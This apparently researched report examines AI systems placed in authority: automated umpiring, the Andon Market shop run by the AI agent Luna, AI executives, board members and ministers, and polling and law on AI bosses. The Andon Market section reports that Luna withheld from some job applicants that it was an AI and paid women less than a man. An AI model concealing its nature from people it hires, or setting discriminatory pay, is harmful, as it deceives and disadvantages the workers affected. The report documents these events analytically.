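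Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so the 54 percent overturn rate is higher than umpires' overall error rate. Umpires call about 94 percent of pitches correctly, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires approved for MLB in 2026 as part of challenge system* (2025). Their accuracy has improved since 2015, when it was 90.4 percent, according to *Umpire accuracy variability and the automated ball strike system*.

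By a rough calculation, challenges correct about a quarter of umpires' mistakes. In MLB's 2025 preseason test, 4.1 challenges a game amounted to 2.6 percent of the pitches umpires had to call, which implies about 158 such pitches a game. If umpires get 6 percent of them wrong, they make nine or ten mistakes a game. Players overturned about 2.3 calls a game in 2026, which would raise overall accuracy from 94 to about 95.5 percent. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025), a law journal article, used earlier results to estimate that challenges correct only a fifth of wrong calls.

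The mistakes that get corrected probably matter more than the average mistake. In the preseason test, players challenged 6.9 percent of called pitches when the next strike or ball would end the batter's turn, compared with 1.9 percent of first pitches. The cameras track every pitch, so MLB could have used them to correct more mistakes, but it chose to leave most of them uncorrected.

Major League Baseball's commissioner, Rob Manfred, said that players' strong preference for challenges over full automation was "a key factor" in the league's choice of system. Some players benefit from umpires' mistakes. Catchers practise *framing*, moving the glove so that a pitch outside the zone looks like a strike, and full automation would make that skill worthless. The pitcher Kevin Gausman got 709 strikes in a decade on pitches outside the zone, according to China Daily's *Seeing things differently* (2026).

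The published results of MLB's fan survey at the preseason games don't show whether fans would have preferred full automation. In the survey, 72 percent said the technology had improved their experience, and 69 percent preferred challenges to human umpires alone, but the results for the second question list only those two options. According to Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026), MLB says its minor league tests of both systems showed a clear preference for challenges.

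Defector also describes a game in which players overturned six of umpire C.B. Bucknor's calls, two of them on consecutive pitches to the same batter. A commentator said those two reversals drew the loudest cheers of the game. Fans may like the challenge system partly because they get to see an umpire proved wrong, which they would lose if the cameras made every call.

### How long adoption took

It is hard to say when the technology became accurate enough. Wimbledon let ball tracking overrule line judges from 2007, so its organisers evidently trusted the system more than the judges 18 years before they removed them. But reviewing a few calls is easier than calling every ball at once on 18 courts, which took more than 450 cameras. The first trial of live machine calls in professional play is a fairer starting point, although a trial doesn't prove that the system was ready.

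| Competition | First trial of live machine calls in the sport or league system | Adoption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Australian Opens | 2017 | 2021 | 4 years |
| Men's tennis tour | 2017 | 2025 | 8 years |
| Wimbledon | 2017 | 2025 | 8 years |
| French Open | 2017 | Not by July 2025 | More than 7 years |
| KBO | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years |
| MLB | 2019 | 2026, for challenges only | 7 years |

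Problems with accuracy explain some of the delay. Associated Press' *Computer Umpires May Be Coming to Baseball* (2019) reports that young players who tried the system that year said it struggled with breaking balls, pitches that curve or drop, when they were high or low in the zone. CBS Sports' *Korean baseball league introduces automated ball-strike system for 2024* (2023) reports that Manfred still spoke of "unresolved operational issues" in June 2023. MLB also spent years trying zones of different shapes and heights. But by 2023 machines were calling every pitch in half the games at the top level of the minor leagues, and the KBO went fully automatic a year later, so accuracy is a poor explanation for MLB's more cautious choice after that.

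Cost is probably a bigger obstacle for small tournaments than for Wimbledon or MLB. The International Tennis Federation now approves line-calling systems at three levels, partly to open the technology to events below the elite level, according to *PlayReplay Electronic Line Calling system given silver-level status*. MLB needs its twelve cameras in every ballpark even for challenges, so cost can't explain much of its decision not to have the system call every pitch.

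Bargaining with the umpires' union seems to have delayed the system less than one might expect. In December 2019 the union agreed to cooperate if MLB adopted it, in a contract that also raised umpires' pay and allowed earlier retirement. Five years later MLB waited for the next contract before announcing details of its preseason test, according to the Associated Press's *MLB, umpires reach 5-year collective bargaining agreement*. *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System* predicts that the union will oppose full automation, even though baseball would still need umpires for other calls. The prospect of that opposition may have influenced MLB even without an open dispute.

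Club presidents made the decision to fully automate in South Korea, whereas MLB's committee had six owners, four players and an umpire. The owners could have outvoted everyone else, but Manfred said the league had worked to make the system acceptable to players. The main obstacle to full automation in MLB therefore seems to be getting players to accept it. But Korean players kept playing after their league imposed it, so the preferences players state beforehand may not reliably predict what they will tolerate.

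### How other offices differ

Whether a ball is in or out doesn't depend on who is playing or how important the point is. People had to decide how high the strike zone should reach, but after that the cameras only had to measure. Measurement could not have settled how lenient Virginia's judges should be with young offenders. Richard Paulsen, one of the Michigan researchers, thinks sport will keep human officials for its more subjective decisions.

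Large mistakes in sport are also obvious at once. Everyone on Centre Court could see that Kartal's shot was long. But the Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto said that umpires hate losing a challenge by less than a tenth of an inch, and nobody can see a difference that small from the stands, so the crowd has to trust the graphic on the scoreboard. It has some reason to, having watched the same system get hundreds of easier calls right, whereas people judging a chief executive's decision to buy a competitor have no easier calls to check first.

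Finally, these machines' decisions require very little obedience. When the system overturns a strike, the umpire announces the new count and the game goes on, whereas hundreds of people must act on an order to close a factory. If a player throws his helmet in protest, a human umpire ejects him. Arguments about balls and strikes accounted for 61.5 percent of MLB's ejections in 2024, according to the Associated Press. No machine has taken over an official's post, either. Plate umpires and chair umpires kept their posts, and most big tennis tournaments abolished the post of line judge.

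## AI systems appointed to posts in business and government

A few companies and governments have named an AI system as a manager, chief executive, board member or minister, whereas the machines that took over line calls in tennis never held a line judge's post. The systems with the most senior titles mostly seem to have little power. An AI system that runs a gift shop in San Francisco has the best-documented power over employees.

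### Andon Market

Andon Labs, which created the vending machine tests, opened the shop in the Cow Hollow district in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Luna runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, and customers talk to it using a telephone in the shop.

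Luna has no legal title. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) says Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer", and Andon Market's website carries a message from "Luna, Owner". But Andon Labs owns the shop (News Anyway, *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores*, 2026), employs the staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Luna gives the instructions, but Andon Labs can reverse any of them.

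Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and held about 20 interviews by video call, with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, and Luna offered some applicants work after a single call. It rejected computer science students who had no retail experience. When one applicant said they couldn't see its face, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Luna did not tell every applicant that it was an AI. Andon Labs says it did so "when directly asked, but didn't always lead with it", Good Morning America reports. Luna explained that mentioning it in the advertisement "would confuse candidates" and probably put off good ones. This guess about acceptance may well be right. But an employee's consent to an AI manager is a good answer to Estlund's question ("what makes you boss?") only if she knew her manager would be an AI when she took the job.

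Luna also set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of the man it had hired, according to SUCCESS. The staff is too small for this to show whether the model discriminates in general. A worker who wanted to complain would have to complain about Andon Labs, her employer.

It is unclear how much Luna decides by itself. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. The Next Web says every decision of consequence has followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be true if most of Luna's decisions are minor ones about products such as greeting cards and tinned seafood. Andon Labs uses software that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff to any breach.

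Some of Luna's decisions were bad. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask whether anyone could come in.

### Seventeen late arrivals in 23 shifts

On 14 August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna, an AI boss, had fired a human employee, which the company believed had never happened before. Ride-hailing apps had already removed drivers, but only by applying a cut-off that managers chose. Luna had written the rule itself and had to judge whether the employee's conduct justified dismissal.

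The rule was in an employee handbook that Luna wrote after someone asked whether the shop had any basic policies. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and lateness after a warning to shorter hours or dismissal, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*.

One employee then began arriving late almost every day. On a Sunday when nobody else was working, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. Another day they said they would arrive at 10:45, Luna told them not to rush because the first hour was always quiet, and they clocked in at 11:08. By then Luna had lost track of the handbook, which Andon Labs says had "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

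Eventually a manager at Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning. It advised against dismissal for now because no earlier formal step was on file, but said it was ready to go further if the manager thought it was underestimating the problem.

The manager replied that people had already held formal conversations with the employee in person, and asked Luna to "think about if this is really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, later admitted to Time magazine that this question was "leading". Luna recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs staff reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Perrigo (2026), in Time's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, dated the dismissal to the month before the announcement. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store* summarises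 that report.

This looks like the reverse of a human front, since a person seems to have largely made up his mind and the AI system supplied the recommendation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Andon Labs had formal authority throughout and probably most of the real authority.

However, the manager also told Luna about earlier conversations it had not known about. Under the handbook, dismissal was appropriate only after a warning, so Luna might have recommended dismissal on that information alone. Because the manager provided the information and the hint together, the case can't show which one led to the recommendation.

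The accounts also differ about what Luna had done before. The Next Web writes that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. Mint, describing the logs, reports that Luna excused every late arrival. The logs fit Mint's version better, because Luna noted that no formal step was on file. The warnings may have come from the humans.

Andon Labs replayed the situation with seven leading AI models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant, so the result probably wasn't specific to one model. But if the replays included the leading question, they show how models respond to a hint from their owner, not how willing they are to dismiss people. A more useful test would be to give the models the attendance record and the handbook and see whether they did anything.

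Luna's later behaviour suggests it might not have. In July an employee warned that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, recorded "no issue". It was also much slower to fire people than to hire them. According to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Luna recommended replacing the dismissed worker with someone who may have been underqualified and had missed their first interview.

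Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner, and that the lab would have stepped in if the dismissal had been illegal or unethical. According to him, the risk so far is that an AI boss is too soft. He doesn't expect this to last, because developers are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals".

### How the staff treated Luna's orders

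The dismissed employee tested what they could get away with. They asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed, then refused. They bought the snacks anyway. Another time, they messaged Luna that they were going out to a store. Nobody else was working, so Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave." The front-door camera then showed an empty shop with the door open.

The snack purchase is a clear case of disobedience, but the second incident may not be, since the employee may have left before reading Luna's reply. Either way, Luna could only send messages and make a record. A manager on the premises could have tried to stop the employee from leaving, or at least looked after the till.

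One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna, the AI manager, kept telling the employee that lateness was fine. The employee might have been late for any boss who didn't object. The lateness is mostly evidence that Luna failed to give a directive, and it would be wrong to count it as refusal to obey a machine.

Felix Carson, who still worked at the shop when Time interviewed him, said of having an AI boss, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." He hoped AI managers would not become common. He also agreed that a human would probably have fired his colleague sooner, according to Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian summary of the Time article.

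Carson accepted Luna's authority in the sense that he kept doing the job, as the bus driver did with her diversion. He did it for the wage, which Andon Labs pays. His zone of indifference is probably narrow, so he might leave as soon as Luna asked for something unusual or another shop offered him work. This is one person's view, and Carson knew he was talking to a journalist about a famous experiment.

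Staff could also be too obedient. Two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something in June, when Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept any payment, even cash, because nobody had authorised it. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and their mugs arrived broken. In a shop with a human manager, a sales assistant would probably have taken the money and explained later. The employee may have had no practical way to record a sale, but may also have learned to leave every decision to Luna.

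The staff were more outspoken at a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs also runs with an AI manager. The manager, called Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. According to the lab's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the baristas then set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strange things Mona had ordered.

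A human manager might have resented that shelf, and a barista might have hesitated to build it. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, people likewise saw little need to pretend to agree with a machine. Mona's staff kept working for it while openly laughing at its decisions, and the café was better off because they spoke up about the eggs. Follett might have approved, since she wanted everyone concerned to study the situation together.

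It is too early to say how well Luna runs the business. The shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, which Time blamed partly on lenient management. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to News Anyway, so five months' rent would be $37,500, nearly the whole fall of $38,814. If the rent comes out of the same account, the shop's sales roughly covered its other expenses. Many new shops run by humans also lose money in their first months.

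OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in the organisation's log of AI incidents, states that the experiment caused significant financial losses. An AI system wrote the summary, and the entry's title links those losses to the firing. The other accounts do not suggest that the shop lost money by dismissing the employee, who had kept it closed.

Andon Labs has kept the experiment going. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode from December 2026, shows Luna's counter display with the name of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. The lab describes its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of its investor, Y Combinator. The dismissal was a failure by that standard because people prompted it, approved it and carried it out, which presumably gave the employee some protection.

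### Chief executives in name

Luna told people what to do every day, though it held no office. The AI chief executives at NetDragon and Dictador seem to have the title but not to give staff daily instructions.

NetDragon announced in August 2022 that it had appointed Tang Yu, an "AI-powered virtual humanoid robot", as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary in the Chinese province of Fujian. The Hong Kong-listed parent company kept its human chief executive. NetDragon said that Tang Yu would speed up work, provide data for decisions and help to make the workplace fair. Most of these are functions of office software. If documents need Tang Yu's approval before they can move on, staff have to comply with it, but its authority then resembles that of warehouse software that assigns pick lists, although Tang Yu also has a face and a title.

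News stories have linked Tang Yu to a rise in NetDragon's share price after the appointment. A share price depends on many things, including sales, interest rates and investor sentiment, so there is no way to tell what the system contributed.

Dictador, a rum company, gave the title of chief executive to a physical robot called Mika in 2022. Mika was built by Hanson Robotics, which also made the better-known robot Sophia. Its tasks included looking for potential customers and choosing artists to design bottles. The following year, one of Dictador's human executives said that people still made the company's major decisions and that Mika would not fire anyone. This makes Mika an adviser at most, and Butler and Spoelstra's suspicion that such appointments are publicity stunts seems right in this case.

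Skyfall AI plans to buy a small business and put its AI in charge, which would give the AI both the title and real control. The start-up does not appear to have announced a purchase since it described the plan in July 2026. Even after a purchase, people will still sign the legal documents, and Skyfall's managers could overrule the AI, just as Andon Labs can overrule Luna. The plan would add to the evidence from Andon Market if the business came with existing employees, because they would have agreed to work for a human.

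### Seats on boards

Unlike a chief executive, a director has no authority to give orders alone. The board decides by vote, and the company's executives carry out its decisions.

The Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures said in 2014 that it had given a board seat to VITAL, a program that assessed biotechnology companies. The firm's human partners could not legally make a program a director, and later described it as an observer. But they agreed not to invest in any company that VITAL hadn't endorsed. If they kept to this, the program had a veto over new investments, which most human directors don't have, though the partners could have dropped the rule at any time.

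International Holding Company, a large conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI system called Aiden Insight as a board observer in February 2024. The system analyses data and contributes to discussions but has no vote. Directors sign the board's resolutions, and nobody has to follow the system's suggestions.

In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. SKAI was trained on years of the fund's internal documents. The human directors can outvote it, and the state, which owns the fund, can remove it.

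A single vote on a board gives an AI little power. Suppose a board has eight human directors and one AI, and decides by simple majority. The AI's vote changes the outcome only when the humans split four to four. If each human voted by tossing a coin, this would happen about 27 percent of the time. Real boards usually agree in advance, so it would happen far less often. SKAI could easily have more influence through its analysis than through its vote, particularly if the other directors haven't read the board papers. Aiden Insight, which has no vote, could have the same influence through its analysis.

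To find out whether these systems influence decisions, someone would have to count how often a board changed its mind after hearing from one or went against its advice. Boards seldom publish that kind of detail, even about their human members.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started in January 2025 as an AI assistant on the Albanian government's services website, where it helped people find the right form and obtain official documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would join his cabinet as the minister responsible for public procurement, the process by which a government chooses the companies it buys from. Albania has long had trouble with corruption in procurement, and Rama promised that Diella would make tenders completely free of it.

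Diella's appointment has little legal basis. The president's decree on the new government made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so Diella is formally his project. He can change its instructions or switch it off, which gives him more direct control than he would have over a human minister, whom he could ask to have replaced.

The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional. When the government presented its programme to parliament on 18 September 2025, a screen showed Diella as a woman in traditional dress, delivering a speech about being there to help people, not to replace them. Opposition members banged on their desks and protested until the session ended early. The governing Socialists approved the cabinet without them.

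This dispute was at least as much about who holds power in Albania as about machines. The opposition had accused Rama's government of corruption for years, and some critics saw Diella as a way to distract from that. If they are right, neither a better model nor a human minister chosen by Rama would have won them over.

Rama said that Diella would take over decisions on tenders step by step, and it is unclear whether it has decided any on its own. Until it does, the officials who run tenders have no decisions from it to follow. If Diella starts to choose winners, the losing companies will be the ones that have to accept its rulings. They will be able to appeal to a commission of human officials and then to the courts, as they could before.

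Rama's argument for the appointment concerned motives more than ability, since a program can't be bribed. Participants in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues took a similar view. But someone could still rig a tender by bribing whoever writes the specification, so that only one company meets it, or whoever maintains the software. Even an honest AI would then award the contract to the wrong company, and the decision might look more respectable than if a human minister had made it.

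Diella would be more convincing if Albania published the reasons for each award and let outsiders check them. It would be easier for a procurement system than for most ministers to give the explanations Lazar asks for, because the bids and scoring rules are already written down.

### Advisers to a cabinet, and candidates for office

The United Arab Emirates gave an AI system a more modest role. In June 2025 the country's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. The system can analyse proposals and advise ministers in meetings, but ministers make the decisions and can ignore its advice.

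This attracted far less protest than Diella did, although a system that advises every minister and federal board could gain more influence than one that handles tenders, especially if ministers have more files than they can read. The difference in protest may partly reflect the two countries' politics, since the Emirates have no elected opposition.

Two men have asked voters to give an AI system power directly. One was Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 with VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology. He promised that VIC would make the decisions and that he would carry them out. Officials put Miller's name on the ballot because only a person could be a candidate. He received about 3 percent of the vote.

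In the British general election that July, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Voters could talk to an AI version of him at any hour, the system would turn their suggestions into policies, and local volunteers would score the policies. Endacott said he would vote in Parliament according to the outcome of this process. He got 179 votes and came last.

Both candidates offered to act openly as a human front for an AI. The mayor or member would have signed documents himself, and city staff would have had to obey the mayor because he held the office. Only a promise would have bound either man to follow the AI. If VIC had generated an instruction to close the library, Miller could have refused, and no court would have forced him to comply.

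OpenAI shut down Miller's chatbot during the campaign because it broke the company's rules on political campaigning, though Miller found a way to carry on. A mayor who had to follow an AI would depend on the company that supplied it. That company could change the mayor's policies with a software update, and voters would have no way to remove the company.

The results are weak evidence about how voters feel about AI. Candidates without a party or a reputation usually do badly, and many people probably took both campaigns as jokes. A fairer test would be an established politician who adopted the same arrangement between elections and then stood again. Her vote could still fall for other reasons, but voters would have had some of the AI's decisions to judge.

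## What people say in surveys about AI bosses, judges and politicians

Opinion polls reach far more people than Andon Labs employs, and pollsters can ask about positions that no AI system has held. But polls record only what people expect to do or would like to happen, not what they actually do.

### Working for an AI

In March 2026, interviewers phoned 1,397 US adults for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked whether people would be willing to have a job in which their "direct supervisor was an AI program that assigned your tasks and set your schedule". Eighty percent were unwilling and 15 percent were willing.

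Adults born since 1981 were only slightly more willing (18 or 19 percent) than those born between 1946 and 1980 (12 or 13 percent). The difference by income was similar, with 20 percent willing in households with less than $50,000 a year and 11 to 13 percent in richer ones. People with less money may find it harder to turn a job down, or may already get their tasks from software. Blue-collar workers were also more willing than white-collar workers (16 percent compared with 11), but the poll included only 800 employed people, so that gap could be due to chance.

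The previous poll had no middle option, but eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* describes a 2026 poll of a technology newsletter's readers that included one. In that poll, 85 percent rejected an AI boss, 13.4 percent said maybe, as long as there was human oversight and a right of appeal, and 1.3 percent would judge an AI boss purely by its results. Readers chose whether to answer, so these figures don't describe workers in general. Nearly all the respondents who were open to the idea wanted a human above the AI, which is roughly what Luna's staff have.

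People respond more favourably to questions about results. A third of workers think an AI boss would make them more productive (Cawley, 2026, *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them*). A worker could believe this and still refuse to work for one, perhaps because she expects the AI to watch her more closely.

Older surveys also look more favourable. In a British survey from 2017, 42 percent of people said they would be comfortable taking orders from a computer. The difference between that figure and Quinnipiac's 15 percent doesn't show that acceptance has fallen, because the surveys covered different countries and taking orders from a computer can mean as little as following a satnav, whereas Quinnipiac described a supervisor who controls the whole working day.

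Nearly half of the executives in a survey by the online course provider edX thought AI could or should take over much of their work. But an executive can want to hand over work and still fight to keep the post, as Narayandas and Zhang would predict. Altman proposed this kind of handover, imagining that he would stay on as the public face.

### Seats in parliament

Spain's IE University has asked Europeans about AI in politics several times, with very different results. In January 2019, a quarter of the 2,500 western European adults it polled preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019). Two years later, IE University reported that 51 percent of Europeans would support giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. In 2024, it found that only 21 percent would trust an AI app to vote on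 their behalf.

Each survey asked about something different, so the apparent boom and collapse in support may be misleading. According to NBC Washington, the 2021 survey asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about having fewer national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. This question combined two proposals, so someone who thinks parliament is too big and too expensive might say yes without caring much who gets the seats.

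Some headlines, including Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), exaggerated this into a wish to replace all MPs. An AI with only a few seats could be outvoted, as can the one on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund.

Answers in 2021 varied greatly by country. In Spain 66 percent were in favour, as were 59 percent in Italy, while 69 percent of people in the UK were against. Outside Europe, about 75 percent of Chinese respondents were in favour and 60 percent of Americans were against, according to Mobiinside, a Korean business site. The sample of about 250 people per country was large enough to show that Spain and the UK stood out, but too small to show whether most Germans were opposed, although 54 percent of those surveyed said no. More than 60 percent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the idea, while most people over 55 did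 not, according to The Living Library.

The large gap between China and the US fits a wider pattern. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust and accept AI more, and say they benefit more from it.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* asked people to imagine an app that used their political opinions to suggest candidates, then asked whether they would trust it to vote for them. About 35 percent of those aged 18 to 24 said yes, compared with 9 percent of those over 65. The share was 33 percent in Poland and 7 percent in the UK. People may be more willing to give an AI an MP's seat than their own vote.

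In *Democracy by algorithm*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) measured the effect of wording by asking the same people about two uses of AI. They surveyed online samples of 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. Participants rated "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

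In the UK, the average score was 2.12 for AI that supports politicians and 1.40 for AI that decides in their place. Nearly four in five Britons gave AI that decides the lowest possible score. In Japan the averages were 2.48 and 2.21, so the distinction mattered much less there. British graduates were keener than other Britons on AI that helps MPs, but less keen on AI that replaces them. The word "robots" may have put some people off, and the averages exclude anyone who answered "don't know".

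### Distrust of politicians

Oscar Jonsson, one of the researchers behind the 2021 survey, linked its result to a "decades long decline of belief in democracy", NBC Washington reports. If he is right, respondents were partly expressing dissatisfaction with their MPs, and support for AI would fall if the MPs improved.

Pickering and colleagues found little sign of this. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI decide. In the UK, trust in government was not clearly linked to views on replacing politicians, but people who trusted the government more were keener on AI that helps MPs. This may be because citizens expect the government to choose and control the AI, and so trust the AI about as much as they trust the government. Albania's opposition treated Diella in much this way.

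Other surveys directly compare trust in AI with trust in politicians. One is Global Dialogues, an international survey run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers the 2025 results, from more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the finding differently, as 30 percent more people trusting their chatbot than their representative. Both descriptions put chatbots ahead of representatives, and only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher than chatbots.

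Trust in a chatbot may not carry over to an AI minister. In the same results, 55 percent of people trusted chatbots, but only about 34 percent trusted the companies that make them. Citizens couldn't stop using an AI minister as they can a chatbot, so they would have to live with its decisions and with the company that supplied it.

In a later round, with 1,103 people in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6 percent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But only 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides for them when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled. So at most about one in ten of the people who rated AI's judgement above their representatives' preferred to have it decide for them.

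This is some of the best polling evidence for Altman's original view, since these people doubted the AI's right to decide more than its ability. But only 8.4 percent wanted another human to decide for them, and about half wanted an AI to explain the issues while they decided themselves. Much of the resistance was therefore to letting anyone else decide, as was partly true in the forecasting experiments. The participants were also unusual in that they were recruited online, two thirds were under 35, and most lived in cities.

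### Judges and other officials

Participants in the same round had to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. If these respondents took the supposition seriously, a more capable AI would not change their minds.

It is hard to say what an accurate criminal sentence would be, though. Some participants may have rejected the idea that sentencing can be accurate, and others may not have believed that an AI's sentences would be accurate.

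Accuracy is easier to define for medical scans, and people still want a human involved. A Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans whom they would rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading scans. Three percent chose the AI alone, 14 percent a human alone and 81 percent both. Wanting both is reasonable if the human catches some of the AI's mistakes, but less so if the human mostly adds new mistakes, as most bail judges did when they overrode the algorithm.

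IE University asked Europeans in ten countries, "Are you comfortable with the following decisions being made by AI?" The decisions included parole and others that officials make.

| Decision | Yes, fully automatic | Yes, with human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers with jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
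| Setting welfare benefits | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Granting immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Granting parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Opposition grows as the decision becomes more serious for the person concerned. In the UK, 79.5 percent opposed using AI in parole decisions, and Romania was the only country where most people favoured it. In every row, most of the support is for AI under human supervision, which could mean a parole board that rethinks each case or one that signs whatever the software recommends.

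The wording of a question can also affect how people answer about welfare and visas. In 2021, IE University reported that a third of Europeans would prefer an algorithm to a human civil servant for these decisions. In 2024, 59 percent were comfortable with AI setting welfare benefits and 49 percent with AI granting visas. Opinion may have changed in three years, but people can also be comfortable with an algorithm without preferring it.

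In the 2024 survey, 86.5 percent of citizens wanted governments to get their approval before using AI in these ways. Such approval is close to the democratic authorisation Lazar asks for.

### Has acceptance risen as AI has improved?

Quinnipiac's 15 percent is a single reading and can't show a trend, though TechRadar's *More and more workers say they'd be happy with an AI boss* presented it as a sign of growing acceptance. Quinnipiac compared several of its 2026 answers with answers from April 2025, but not the answers to the question about supervisors.

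Global Dialogues did repeat one relevant question, whether AI could make better decisions for people than their representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly with each round between March and August 2025. Agreement was 38 percent in one of those rounds and 36.6 percent in the later round of 1,103 people. With about 1,000 people in each round, differences this small are within sampling error, so agreement has been roughly flat.

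General trust in AI hasn't grown either. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans using AI to research topics rose from 37 to 51 percent, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. The share who trusted its information most or almost all of the time stayed at about 21 percent, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that trust fell while use increased.

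AI systems improved considerably over that year, so stated acceptance did not simply follow capability. This counts against the view that people will accept AI office-holders once they perform well, but doesn't refute it, because hardly anyone has seen an AI boss or minister at work, let alone doing the job well. People's answers may also have reflected other worries, such as losing their jobs to AI, which worried more Americans in 2026 than the year before.

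### Saying no and clocking in

In a Quinnipiac poll, four in five Americans said they would be unwilling to have a job in which their supervisor was an AI program that assigned their tasks and set their schedule. Yet many couriers and warehouse staff already work under software that does much the same.

One explanation is that the question didn't mention pay. Felix Carson, who stayed at Luna's shop for the wage, might well have told a pollster that he was unwilling to work for an AI. A more useful question would ask how much more the same job would have to pay under an AI boss than under a human one for respondents to take it. Barnard's theory suggests that many people who refuse would accept if the pay were high enough.

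Other people may not think of a delivery app as AI, or as a supervisor. In the 2024 European survey, 61 percent of people were unaware of any public services that their government used AI to deliver, and in the UK the figure was 74 percent. Someone who objects to AI setting benefits may have received them for years without knowing how the office calculated them.

Polls can also overstate acceptance. Europeans who said in 2021 that they would give parliamentary seats to an algorithm had no reason to expect that it would happen. An AI minister could also lose supporters if its first budget favoured other people, much as AI managers lost supporters when they gave the bonus to someone else.

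Survey answers predict people's behaviour better for elected posts than for workplace bosses, because voters who dislike an AI candidate can choose someone else, while a courier who refuses an app's orders loses her income. A company may therefore learn little about its staff from the 80 percent who say they would refuse an AI supervisor, but a party thinking of running an AI for office should take the British answers seriously.

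## Laws that require a human in the post

If an AI manager dismisses a shop assistant and she refuses to leave, the outcome depends on whether a court upholds the dismissal and the police remove her. Law is in this sense a form of acceptance, because it settles in advance whose directives judges, police officers and registrars will enforce. Staff can quickly change their minds about an AI boss, but only a legislature or a court can change the law.

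Some rules restrict who may hold a post. Others let a machine do the work but require a person to oversee or review it, and a few reserve a single decision for people.

### Directors, ministers and judges

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, each member of a company's board "shall be a natural person", meaning a human being, not a company. California and Nevada have the same requirement, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and directors in Nevada must also be at least 18.

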